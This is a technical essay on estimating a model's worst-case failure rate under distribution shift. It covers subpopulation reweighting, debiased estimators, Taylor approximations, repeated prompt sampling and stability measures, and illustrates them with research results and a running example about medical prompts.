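*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) lets the analyst choose the core attributes that define the subpopulations. Its example of the danger of choosing too few is a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors vary significantly across combinations of age and race, but a breakdown by age alone or race alone doesn't show this. For a language model, the core attributes could include topic, language and prompt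 length. A sensible rule is to include every feature whose mix could plausibly change, since the resulting bound covers no other change.

### Holding part of the mix fixed

Sometimes an analyst also knows that part of the mix will stay the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues account for this by sorting the variables into the three groups described earlier. If Z denotes the fixed variables and M the ones that may shift, the conditional failure rate is now f(M, Z).

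They then look for the worst subsample of a stated size. Let s be its share of the population, and let h(M, Z), between 0 and 1, be the chance that a case with those values belongs to it. The problem is to

maximise E_P[h(M, Z)f(M, Z)] / s subject to E_P[h(M, Z) | Z] = s for every value of Z

The constraint takes the same share s of the cases at each value of Z, so the mix of Z stays the same. Each case has weight h/s, which is at most 1/s, so fixing the share is equivalent to capping the weights at Γ = 1/s.

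(Subbaswamy and colleagues write the share as 1 − α, while Li and colleagues write it as α, so an α of 0.2 means a cap of 1.25 in one paper and 5 in the other.)

The dual has the same form as the dual for an ordinary weight cap, except that each value of Z has its own threshold:

worst-case failure rate = min over η of E_P[η(Z) + Γ max(f(M, Z) − η(Z), 0)]

The best η(Z) is a quantile of f among the cases with that Z. The worst subsample includes the cases where f is above this threshold and excludes those where it is below.

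Suppose the developer in the running example expects the shares of everyday, coding and medical prompts to stay the same, but thinks the share of medical prompts that are hard could double. With a cap of 2, hard questions go from 20% to 40% of medical prompts, which raises the medical failure rate from 12% to 21.5% and the overall rate from 0.2% to about 0.30%. If the shares of the three categories could change as well, the overall rate could reach 0.37% under the same cap.

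### Why predicted failure rates give a biased estimate

In practice, nobody knows f. The evaluation set records whether each case failed, and when the attributes are numerous or continuous, few cases share the same values. Both papers therefore train a second model, f̂, to predict the loss from the attributes.

The plug-in estimate replaces f with f̂ in the dual, so any error in f̂ affects the estimate directly. Flexible machine learning methods usually smooth out extremes to avoid fitting noise. For example, if f̂ gives medical prompts a failure rate of 9% when the true rate is 12%, the plug-in estimate for the worst hundredth of the running example is 9%, three points too low. This error shrinks slowly as more data is collected, because flexible methods need a lot of data to learn f well.

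The remedy is to compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes on the cases in the worst subsample. The debiased estimate is

plug-in estimate + Γ × average over all cases of h(L − f̂)

where h is 1 for cases that f̂ places in the worst subsample and 0 for the rest. In the example, the selected prompts fail three points more often than predicted, and adding those three points gives 12%.

The correction works only if f̂ was not trained on the outcomes it is compared with. Otherwise a chance failure could raise the prediction for its own case, move that case into the worst subsample, and then count again in the average. Both papers avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the evaluation set into several parts, train f̂ on all but one, and calculate the estimate on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and average the estimates.

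Li and colleagues argue that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is not debiased. That estimator treats the threshold η as a second fitted quantity, alongside f̂, so they argue that it would also need a correction for errors in η. They also think the published proof is wrong. In the plug-in part of their own estimator, they recalculate the threshold on the held-out data.

The difference between the two estimators may be smaller than this suggests. Take the case with no fixed variables. On held-out data, the expected value of the disputed estimate is

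η + Γ E_P[(f − η) over cases with f̂ ≥ η]

If f̂ is correct and η is slightly off, the error has almost no effect, because the true threshold minimises this expression. If η is correct and f̂ is slightly off, the only cases wrongly added to or dropped from the subsample are those near the threshold, where f − η is close to zero. Small errors in either quantity therefore have only a second-order effect, which is what debiasing is supposed to achieve. The complaint about the written proof could still be right.

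The formula also implies that when the selected cases make up exactly 1/Γ of the population, the expected value of the debiased estimate is their true failure rate. In a safety evaluation, this means the estimate is too low on average if f̂ ranks the cases badly, because the selected cases then fail less often than the worst subpopulation of that size. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn of a related problem, that smoothing can hide rare regions with high losses when the subsample is small.

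Both papers prove that, under their assumptions, the error of the debiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error in f̂ can shrink more slowly than this, but it must shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The estimate is then approximately normal, which gives a confidence interval.

Li and colleagues also prove bounds for a finite sample. One depends on the complexity of the class of models used for f̂, which makes the bound useless for large neural networks. Another replaces complexity with the prediction error of f̂ on held-out data, but it includes a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For 10,000 results, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, before multiplying by the weight cap and an unspecified constant. A guarantee of this kind is unlikely to be useful for a failure rate of 0.2%.

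### Tests on patients and satellite images

To test their method on the sepsis models, Subbaswamy and colleagues used data from 278,947 emergency department visits to Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. Their evaluation set was 10,000 held-out patients. They held the mix of demographics and disease fixed and let the ordering of laboratory tests shift.

A second hospital, Hospital B, had similar patients, but its doctors ordered tests for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The worst subsample of Hospital A's patients had an ordering rate of 23% when it made up 39% of those patients, which corresponds to a weight cap of about 2.6. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was close to its estimated accuracy on that subsample, and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

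This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the researchers needed Hospital B's ordering rate to pick the share. The close match may also be partly luck, because a worst case is only meant to be a limit. Many changes in ordering would produce a rate of 23%, and most should do less damage than the worst one.

As the subsamples became smaller, the link between having sepsis and having a test order weakened, which suggests that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients indiscriminately. The researchers also compared the model with one trained to withstand changes in test ordering. The second model was significantly more accurate on its own worst subsamples once the share fell to 0.1 or below (a cap of 10 or more).

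The share is as hard to choose as any other shift budget. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the size of a group that matters. In their warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, so a share of 5% covers every group of that size. Alternatively, the analyst can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case still meets it, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. In the running example, with three categories and a maximum failure rate of 1%, the certificate is 17%, so any subpopulation that mixes the categories and makes up at least 17% of the prompts has a failure rate of 1% or less. A smaller certificate is better because it covers more subpopulations.

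Li and colleagues first checked their estimator on simulated data for which they could calculate the true value. They ran it 40 times at each sample size from 1,000 to 256,000, and the estimates approached the true value as the sample size grew. They then compared four models for warfarin dosage on data from 4,788 patients. A plain linear regression did about as well as the more complicated models, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for all four models, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average.

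Their satellite image experiment is a better test because it has later data to compare with. The task was to classify images into 62 kinds of building or land use. Four models had similar accuracy on 11,483 validation images from before 2014, and the researchers calculated worst-case losses on those images alone. They then looked at 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Average loss, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
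|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

An analyst would have picked DenseNet IRM based on average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP WiSE-FT based on worst-case loss. CLIP WiSE-FT, which is built on a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, did best on the later images by every measure in the table. With only four models, this is modest evidence that worst-case estimates can rank models correctly. It doesn't show that they predict how bad the later results will be.

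### Shifts in a few named parameters

The worst subsample can still be unrealistic. In an example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022), doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the subsample is less than 27% of the data, the worst one contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who weren't, a pattern that no hospital's testing policy would produce.

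They let the analyst name the changes that could happen and give each one a parameter. For a yes/no variable, the parameter δ is added to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. The analyst can use one δ for all patients or separate ones for sick and healthy patients, and then limits the overall size of the parameters.

Finding the worst parameters by reweighting is difficult. The estimated loss can have many local peaks, and it becomes noisy when some weights are large. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near δ = 0 with a second-order Taylor expansion:

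E_δ[L] ≈ E_P[L] + δᵀg + ½δᵀHδ

In the simplest case, the vector g is the covariance between the loss and the shifting variables, and the matrix H is the covariance between the loss and the products of those variables' deviations from their means. If the mechanism depends on other variables, such as disease status, g and H are averages of the covariances computed with those other variables held fixed. An analyst can estimate g and H from the evaluation set without computing weights. Standard algorithms then quickly find the δ of limited length that maximizes the approximate loss.

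In the running example, let δ be the change in the log-odds that a prompt is medical. Then g is 0.00118 and H is 0.00116.

| Medical share | δ | Approximate failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| 5% | 1.65 | 0.55% | 0.68% |
| 20% | 3.21 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The approximation is good for a doubling of medical prompts but too low for larger changes. For a shift in a single variable, Thams and colleagues show that the error is at most half the squared length of δ times the largest change in H at any point between no shift and the full shift, where the size of a change is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For the 5% share, the bound is 0.54 percentage points, while the actual error is 0.12. Computing the bound requires H under the shifted mixes, which takes some of the reweighting that the approximation was meant to avoid.

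Their main experiment used computer-generated images of faces, so that they could generate new images after a shift and measure its real effect. A classifier guessed gender from the image with 91.2% accuracy. The shift's 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick appeared in different groups. They searched for the worst shift of length 2 or less on 100 simulated validation sets, using both the Taylor approximation and ordinary reweighting.

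The shifts found with the Taylor approximation lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for those found by reweighting. They lowered it more in 96% of the simulations. One of these shifts raised the proportion of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, among other changes. The search took 0.01 seconds with the Taylor approximation and 2.14 seconds with reweighting.

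Reweighting also overestimated the harm from the shifts it found, predicting an average accuracy of 82.1% when the real figure was 88.9%. The search had settled on parameters for which the estimate happened to be too pessimistic. When the researchers used reweighting only to evaluate the shifts found by the Taylor method, it was about as accurate as the Taylor estimate. The error therefore came from searching for a maximum in noisy estimates, which is also the main difficulty with language models.

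Named parameters make the worst case easier to interpret, but they cover only the changes the analyst thought of. Thams and colleagues point out that the result can be too optimistic if an important change is missing. In the face experiment, for instance, no parameter covered a change in how a bald person looks in a photograph.

### Sampling each prompt several times

A developer can send a language model the same prompt repeatedly. If the model fails on k of m attempts, k/m estimates its failure rate conditional on that prompt, without categories or a second model.

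*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses this approach with safety prompts, treating each attempt as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. Keita Broadwater, who wrote the paper, sampled each prompt three times and then 100 times, both at temperature 0, the setting that makes outputs least random. All four models had fewer failure-free prompts after 100 attempts than after three, so some failures are intermittent even at temperature 0, and a few attempts can miss them. The estimated rates settled after about 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. Broadwater warns that attempts may not be fully independent, for example because they share the same servers, which would make the estimates less precise than they look.

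Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in test results into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from the model's random answers to the same question. For failures, this is

p(1 − p) = Var_P(f) + E_P[f(1 − f)]

Repeated sampling reduces only the random part. With m attempts per prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rates is

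Var_P(f) + E_P[f(1 − f)] / m

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, derive the same inflation for computer simulations in general. The inflation raises the estimated worst-case failure rate, because some prompts look riskier than they are and the worst mix gives them extra weight. For chi-squared divergence, the bound is p + √(ρV), where V is this variance, so inflating V raises the bound.

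The next table shows the effect in the running example, assuming that every prompt has its category's failure rate and ignoring the error from having only 10,000 prompts.

| Attempts per prompt | KL budget of 0.05 nats | Chi-squared budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.92% |
| 20 | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| 100 | 0.79% | 0.60% |
| Unlimited | 0.74% | 0.58% |

With one attempt per prompt, k/m is the recorded outcome, so the bound is the unrestricted one. Twenty attempts remove most of the excess because about 93% of the variance in the example is random. If the model always failed on 12 of the medical prompts and never on the other 88, more attempts would change nothing for those prompts.

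The meaning of the conditional failure rate also depends on whether the prompt wording varies. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation in results into item difficulty, sensitivity to prompt wording, and differences between runs. If an analyst repeats the same text on every attempt, the rate applies only to that text. Varying the wording between attempts gives a rate for the underlying question, but the bound then assumes that the mix of wordings stays the same.

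### More prompts or more attempts

Suppose the developer can judge T outputs in total, from m attempts on each of n prompts. One attempt on each of T prompts is best for estimating the ordinary failure rate p, because every new prompt reduces both kinds of variation. Estimating a worst-case failure rate also requires repeated attempts on each prompt. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes the same problem in financial risk, including for the tail averages that correspond to a weight cap. The estimate varies a lot between samples if there are too few scenarios, and is biased if there are too few simulations per scenario.

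Zhang and Chen work out how best to split a budget T between prompts and attempts per prompt when estimating the variance of conditional averages, which determines the chi-squared bound. The number of prompts should grow in proportion to T^(2/3) and the number of attempts on each in proportion to T^(1/3). If the budget is eight times as large, there should be four times as many prompts and twice as many attempts on each. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) gives the same rule for cases where nothing is known about how f varies between inputs.

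In the running example, Zhang and Chen's formula splits a million outputs into about 6,500 prompts with 150 attempts each, and 10,000 outputs into about 300 prompts with 33 attempts each. Only three of those 300 would be medical prompts, so the estimate would be poor. The formula finds the best available split, but that may not be good enough when the risky prompts are rare. Including more medical prompts and then weighting them down to their true share would help.

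For chi-squared divergence, two attempts per prompt are enough in principle. Zhang and Chen use the fact that the covariance between two outputs for the same input equals the variance of the conditional average, so paired outputs give Var_P(f) without the inflation. When failures are rare, however, the pairs contain little information. Of 10,000 prompts in the running example, the model would fail both attempts on only one or two. Two attempts are not enough for the KL bound, because it depends on the whole distribution of f.

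Fitting a model across prompts makes better use of a small budget because results for one prompt help predict the failure rate of similar ones. The debiased estimators use f̂ for this, and grouping prompts into categories is a crude version of the same approach.

A check that needs fewer outputs is to rerun only the prompts that failed. In the running example, rerunning each of the 20 failed prompts 50 times takes 1,000 outputs. The model would fail on about 7.3% of these reruns, so most of the original failures were due to chance. If users sent the failed prompts 14 times as often, as in the unrestricted worst case, the overall failure rate would be about 0.39%. This input shift is within the budget, so the worst input shift must be at least as bad. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case failure rate under an input shift therefore lies between 0.39% and 2.9%. If the reruns had failed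 almost every time, the lower figure would have been close to 2.9%, and the unrestricted bound would have been about right.

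## The smallest shift that makes the failure rate unacceptable

Suppose the developer in the running example can tolerate a failure rate of up to 1%. The smallest shift that raises the rate from 0.2% to 1% has a KL divergence of about 0.008 nats if any test result can gain or lose weight, and about 0.09 nats if only the mix of everyday, coding and medical prompts can change. Both figures are stability measures, and a larger value means the distribution has to change more before the failure rate becomes unacceptable.

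A limit on the failure rate, such as 1%, is often easier to choose than a shift budget because the developer can base it on something they already know. For example, the support team might be able to handle 10,000 bad answers per million, or the product that the model replaces might fail 1% of the time.

In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn compare this approach with the defence of the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Some unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, might have explained the link. Nobody knew how strong such a factor was, but statisticians calculated that it would have to be implausibly strong to overturn the finding.

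### Reading the worst-case curve backwards

The worst-case curve gives the highest failure rate for each shift budget, and the stability measure is the inverse of that curve. The stability measure is at most ρ exactly when some mix within ρ nats of P has a failure rate of 1% or more.

For yes/no failures and an unrestricted shift, the measure is kl(y‖p), the KL budget at which the worst-case failure rate reaches the limit y. With p = 0.2% and y = 1%, this is 0.0081 nats. The nearest unacceptable mix gives each of the 20 failures a weight of 5 and each success a weight of 0.992.

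If only the proportions of the three categories can change, the nearest unacceptable mix has weights of 0.92 for everyday prompts, 1.01 for coding prompts and 7.7 for medical prompts. Medical prompts rise from 1% to 7.7% of the total, and the size of the whole shift is 0.092 nats. The table gives the results for other limits.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Any case can shift | Only the three categories can shift | Medical share in the nearest category mix |
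|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0016 nats | 0.019 nats | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.0081 nats | 0.092 nats | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.028 nats | 0.31 nats | 16% |
| 5% | 0.11 nats | 1.2 nats | 41% |

For a limit above 12%, the category measure is infinite, because the model fails only 12% of the time even when every prompt is medical. The smallest unacceptable shift can also be measured in other ways. If the only restriction is a cap on the weights, the smallest cap that allows a failure rate of 1% is y/p = 5. The subpopulation-size certificate of Li and colleagues is the corresponding measure when only the inputs can shift.

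The unrestricted formula uses only the failure rate p from the test results, so it gives the same value for any two models with the same failure rate. Suppose a second model also fails on 20 of the 10,000 prompts, but 18 of the failures are on everyday prompts, two are on coding prompts and none are on medical prompts. Its unrestricted measure is still 0.0081 nats, but it fails on at most 0.22% of the prompts in any category, so no change in the category mix could raise its failure rate to 1%. To compare models by their stability, an analyst has to restrict the shift or use a graded measure of harm.

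### Calculating the measure

For graded harm, or for conditional failure rates that differ from prompt to prompt, there is no closed form, but a search over one number is enough. Take the tilted distribution Q_θ, whose weights are exp(θL − Λ(θ)), where Λ(θ) = log E_P[exp(θL)] as before. Any other distribution Q satisfies

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_θ) + θE_Q[L] − Λ(θ)

To see this, split log(dQ/dP) into log(dQ/dQ_θ) plus log(dQ_θ/dP) and average over Q. The divergence D(Q‖Q_θ) is never negative. So if Q has an average loss of at least y, and θ is at least zero, its distance from P is at least θy − Λ(θ). The best choice of θ gives the exact answer:

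stability measure = sup over θ ≥ 0 of θy − Λ(θ)

The two sides are equal when the tilt brings the average loss to exactly y, because Q_θ is then one of the unacceptable mixes. In the running example, this happens at θ = 1.62. Using θ = 1 gives 0.0066 nats instead of 0.0081, so a search that misses the best θ makes the model look less stable than it is. If only the inputs can shift, f(X) replaces L, and the best θ for the three categories is 17.7.

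Namkoong and colleagues estimate the measure by replacing the average over P with the average over the n recorded losses:

estimate = sup over θ of θy − log((1/n) Σ exp(θLᵢ))

They also connect the measure to large deviations theory, which studies how often averages stray far from their expected values. This gives nats a concrete meaning. If the mix of prompts never changes, the chance that a batch of m prompts has a failure rate of y or more is at most exp(−m × the stability measure). For 1,000 prompts and y = 1%, this bound is about 1 in 3,400, and the true chance is about 1 in 22,000.

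### Why severe limits need more data

The further the limit is above the average, the more the estimate depends on rare, extreme losses. Namkoong and colleagues work out how much this matters for losses that have no maximum and whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−σt). They compare these losses with a gamma distribution whose shape α is between ½ and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of the estimate shrinks as

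- n^(−1/2) when σy < 2α
- n^(−α/(σy)) when σy is larger.

The change comes from the variance of exp(θL). An average of n values has the usual 1/√n error only if the values have finite variance, which here requires 2θ < σ. A higher limit y requires a stronger tilt. For the gamma distribution, the best θ is σ − α/y, which exceeds σ/2 exactly when σy exceeds 2α. Beyond that point, a few of the largest losses dominate the average.

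If the limit is 4/σ, which is at least four times the average loss, and α is close to 1, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data, rather than the four times needed when it shrinks as n^(−1/2).

A better estimator would not improve this rate. The proof constructs two distributions that are almost the same up to some high loss and differ beyond it. A sample of size n isn't enough to distinguish them reliably, yet their stability measures differ by about the error above. The rate also gets worse as σ increases, because extreme losses become rarer and the sample contains less evidence about them. If σ is unknown, the error can't shrink faster than 1/log n, so going from ten thousand results to a hundred million would at most halve it.

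For failure rates, the error shrinks as 1/√n at any fixed limit, because L is never above 1 and so exp(θL) always has a finite variance. The error is still larger for higher limits. With 10,000 results, the standard error of the unrestricted measure is about 0.002 nats for a limit of 1% and 0.02 nats for a limit of 10%. Slower convergence is a problem for harms such as money lost, where a developer may most want to know about severe deterioration.

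### Comparing systems by their stability

In their first experiment, Namkoong and colleagues simulated a server that handles three types of job, where the cost of a job grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. They compared three policies for choosing the next job. The first took jobs in order of arrival, the second used a simple index (the current cost of waiting multiplied by the speed of service), and the third was a neural network trained in the same simulator. They ran each policy 100,000 times and set the limit at about twice the network's average cost.

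| Policy | Average cost | Stability measure (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Index rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Order of arrival | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The network had the lowest average cost, but the index rule was slightly more stable, and that advantage grew at higher limits. The researchers also simulated five changes, including a sudden rise in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service. The index rule held up better than the network, even though it kept using the old service rates. Without these simulations, the 0.011-nat difference in the table would not have been convincing.

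The second experiment used real changes over time. The researchers trained three models on 2015 data from a US health survey of people on low incomes to predict whether someone had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed only ten of the 396 features to shift, including employment, years of education and the number of home visits by health workers. For each model, they trained another model to predict the first one's error rate from those ten features. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the test error.

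| Model | Test error | Stability measure (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

In the survey data up to 2018, LightGBM became much less accurate while the other two models stayed about the same. LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which had changed a lot. The stability measure had correctly ranked LightGBM last, but the test errors had not revealed the problem.

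However, the sizes of the gaps between the models' measures were misleading. The random forest's measure was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, but in later years the random forest performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. I would trust it to identify a fragile model, but not to rank two reasonably stable ones.

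### When a conclusion changes sign

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings. A study might find, for example, that a treatment helps on average. They look for the nearest distribution under which the effect is zero and define

s = exp(−D(Q‖P))

for that distribution. The s-value runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the finding. For an average E_P[Z], it equals the smallest value of E_P[exp(λZ)] over all λ, which is the dual above in another form.

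A directional s-value allows only the distribution of a chosen variable E to change, so the conditional average of Z given E replaces Z in the formula, just as f replaces L for an input shift. An analyst can calculate the value for one variable at a time to find which changes threaten a conclusion.

The example is a US employment programme from the 1970s that randomly assigned 722 people to receive help or not. The programme raised later earnings by an average of $820, with a standard deviation of $492. A shift in age, education, race or previous earnings alone could reverse the sign of this effect, and the result was most sensitive to age, education and previous earnings. The sign also reversed within the data, where the estimated effect was $1,637 for a subset of 445 participants that other researchers had selected earlier and −$848 for the rest. The two groups differed in several characteristics,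 but both estimates are noisy, with standard deviations of about $660.

To adapt the s-value to a failure limit of 1%, let Z = L − 0.01. The average of Z is negative now and reaches zero when the failure rate reaches 1%. In the running example, s is 0.992 if any case can shift and 0.91 if only the categories can shift.

Comparing two models on the same prompts works in the same way. Let Z be model B's failure indicator minus model A's, so that a positive average means A is safer. If only A fails on a share a of the prompts, and only B fails on a share b, the s-value has a closed form:

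s = 1 − (√b − √a)²

Suppose A is the model in the running example, with 20 failures, and B has 40, of which 10 are on prompts that A also fails. Then only A fails on a = 0.1% of prompts, only B fails on b = 0.3%, and a shift of 0.0005 nats would make their failure rates equal. The smallest such shift makes the prompts that only A fails 1.7 times as common.

If only the mix of the three categories can change, the answer depends on where B fails. If 27 of its failures are on everyday prompts, 9 on coding and 4 on medical, the models have equal failure rates when medical prompts reach 3.4% of the mix, a shift of 0.018 nats. At 5% medical, A fails on 0.68% of prompts and B on 0.55%, even though A failed half as often as B in the test.

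Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which corresponds to a shift of less than 0.51 nats. For a model that fails 0.2% of the time, any failure-rate limit below 15% would trigger this warning if the weight of any case can change, so the threshold is of little use for rare failures. In the version of their paper published in 2023, they point to a library of reference values that Devaux and Egami built from survey data. Those values are a better basis for a threshold than a single number.

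### Altering the test cases as well

Reweighting can make a recorded prompt more common, but it can't alter the prompt itself. The stability criterion of Blanchet and colleagues allows both kinds of change and penalizes each. The penalty for altering a case is c₁ times the squared distance between its old and new features, multiplied by its weight. The penalty for changing the weight from 1 to w is c₂(w log w − w + 1), the KL penalty. The criterion is the lowest total penalty, averaged over all cases, at which the loss reaches the limit.

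With c₁ infinite and c₂ = 1, no case can change and the criterion is the stability measure above. With c₂ infinite, only the cases themselves can change. For yes/no failures, the general dual is

lowest cost = sup over h ≥ 0 of hy − c₂ log E_P[exp(max(h − c₁d*, 0)/c₂)]

where d* is the squared distance from a case to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. A recorded failure has d* = 0, and a near miss has a small d*, so near misses now count against the model.

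Suppose that 200 of the successful prompts in the running example would fail after a small rewording, that each rewording has size 0.5, and that c₂ = 1. The smallest shift that brings the failure rate to 1% rewords 67 of these prompts and makes the original 20 failures 1.6 times as common. Its size is 0.0037, less than half of the 0.0081 needed with reweighting alone.

Blanchet and colleagues plotted the most sensitive distribution for a simple classifier with 200 data points. When only the points' weights could change, a few points near the decision boundary gained most of the weight, while many points moved a long way when only their positions could change. Allowing both gave moderate changes of each kind, which they consider more realistic.

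Of three neural networks that predict income from US census survey data, the one with ordinary training was the least stable. The network trained on deliberately altered inputs was the most stable when altering cases added little to the measured size of the shift, and the network trained to emphasise high-loss cases was the most stable when reweighting added little. The same pattern appeared in predictions of public health insurance and of deaths among COVID-19 patients in Brazil. A model that is stable against one kind of change can therefore be fragile against another.

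The criterion can also allow changes to only one feature at a time. In the income task, both a neural network and a logistic regression were unusually sensitive to the feature that records whether someone is American Indian, so the researchers checked accuracy by racial group. The network was right 82% of the time overall, but only 72% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Training on altered values of that one feature raised the lowest group accuracy more than training on altered values of all the racial features did.

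Age was the sensitive feature in the COVID-19 task. The logistic regression tended to predict survival for patients under 40 and death for those aged 70 or over, whatever their symptoms. Its accuracy in these groups was high, but its macro F1 score, which weights deaths and survivals equally, was low. Separate models for each age group improved the score considerably.

For language models, the main difficulty is defining the distance between two prompts, including how many nats to assign to a given rewording. The recorded results are also no longer enough to determine d*, because it depends on what the model would do with prompts that nobody has tested.

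### Working backwards from a stressed figure

Risk managers use a nearest bad distribution for diagnosis as well as measurement. In reverse sensitivity analysis, they impose a worse value on the output and look at how the inputs have changed. Pesenti (2021), in *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling*, describes four steps:

1. Choose a stress on the output, such as a 10% rise in expected shortfall.
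2. Find the closest output distribution that satisfies it.
3. Turn this into weights on the simulated scenarios, by dividing the new probability density of each output by the old one.
4. Compare the inputs with and without the weights.

An earlier form of the method measured closeness with KL divergence. Pesenti uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the loss scale and allows a wider range of stresses. For yes/no failures, both distances lead to the same weights because the failure rate determines the whole output distribution.

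The reverse sensitivity measure summarises the fourth step by dividing the change in an input's average by the largest change the same weights could cause if we reassigned them among the scenarios. It is 1 if the highest weights fall on the input's highest values, −1 if they fall on its lowest, and 0 if the weights and the input are independent.

In the running example, stressing the failure rate to 1% raises the share of medical prompts from 1% to 1.5%. If all 20 weights of 5 had gone to medical prompts, the share would have been 1.8%, so the measure for medical prompts is about 0.60. It is 0.18 for coding prompts and −0.83 for everyday prompts. A developer could find the problem with medical prompts this way without suspecting it or choosing a mix to test in advance.

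Pesenti applies the method to an insurer with losses at ten locations. One stress raised the average of the worst 5% of total losses by 1% and held the average of the worst 20% fixed. The average loss at each location fell slightly, because losses elsewhere in the distribution had to fall to compensate. A harsher stress that raised both averages increased the losses at every location. An analyst's choice of what to hold fixed can therefore change the conclusion, even when the main stress looks similar.

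### When the nearest shift is an unlikely one

The smallest shift that all these methods look for need not be a likely one. Real shifts have causes, such as holidays, new customers or a product launch, and these don't tend to raise the failure rate through the smallest possible change in the mix. However, if the mix never changed and a large batch reached a 1% failure rate by luck, the batch would most probably look like the nearest unacceptable mix.

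The weekend rise in personal use of Claude, for example, is a shift of at least 0.04 nats, about five times the unrestricted stability measure in the running example. This shift may have no effect on the model's failure rate, but a developer who compared only the two numbers might expect the rate to become unacceptable every weekend.

The usual reply is to restrict the directions in which the mix can move, as the directional s-value and the health survey experiment do. In the running example, restricting the shift to the three categories raises the measure from 0.008 to 0.09 nats. The nearest unacceptable mix then has 7.7% medical prompts, and the developer can check usage records to see whether that is plausible.

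A large stability measure is reassuring whether or not the nearest bad mix is likely, because every allowed mix closer than that one has an acceptable failure rate. A small measure shows only that a bad mix exists nearby, so the next step is to examine that mix and judge how likely it is.

This result is reassuring only for the kinds of shift the analyst allowed. If the 20 hard medical questions from the earlier example can become more common on their own, the smallest shift that makes the failure rate unacceptable drops from 0.09 to 0.024 nats. The failure rate then reaches 1% when such questions make up only 1.8% of the mix.

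## Reweighting the test results to match a stated scenario

We find the nearest unacceptable mix by setting a condition on the failure rate. The same calculation can use a condition on the inputs instead, and it then gives the failure rate. Suppose the developer in the running example expects medical prompts to rise from 1% to 3% of the total. The closest mix with 3% medical prompts is 0.013 nats from the original and has a failure rate of 0.44%.

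This approach suits a developer who knows roughly what will change, for example that a hospital chain has signed up as a customer, or that a new feature will probably double the average length of conversations. Many reweightings of the test results could match these facts, and the minimum-divergence projection is the one that stays closest to the original test distribution.

### Deriving the closest mix

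Each condition sets the average of some feature φ(x) to a target t. For the medical scenario, φ is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for the others, and t is 0.03. For conversation length, φ is the number of turns and t is twice the current average. If there are several conditions, φ and t are lists with one entry for each. The problem is to

minimise E_P[w log w] subject to w ≥ 0, E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[wφ] = t

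Now take the tilted distribution Q_ξ, whose weights are exp(ξ·φ)/Z(ξ), with Z(ξ) = E_P[exp(ξ·φ)]. Here ξ has one number for each condition, and ξ·φ multiplies each feature by its number and adds up the results. Any distribution Q satisfies

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_ξ) + ξ·E_Q[φ] − log Z(ξ)

This is the identity behind the stability measure, with φ in place of L. Every Q that fits the scenario has E_Q[φ] = t, so the last two terms are the same for all of them. Only the first term differs, and it is zero when Q is Q_ξ. So if some ξ gives the tilted distribution an average φ of exactly t, that distribution is closer than any other that fits the scenario.

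To find this ξ, we minimise

H(ξ) = log Z(ξ) − ξ·t

This is the convex dual of the original problem. Its slope is the tilted average of φ, minus t, so it is zero exactly when the scenario holds. There is one unknown for each condition, however many test results there are. The smallest divergence is −H at the solution.

In the medical scenario, ξ is 1.12. Medical prompts get a weight of 3 and all other prompts a weight of 0.98:

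q = (12 × 3 + 8 × 0.98) / 10,000 ≈ 0.44%

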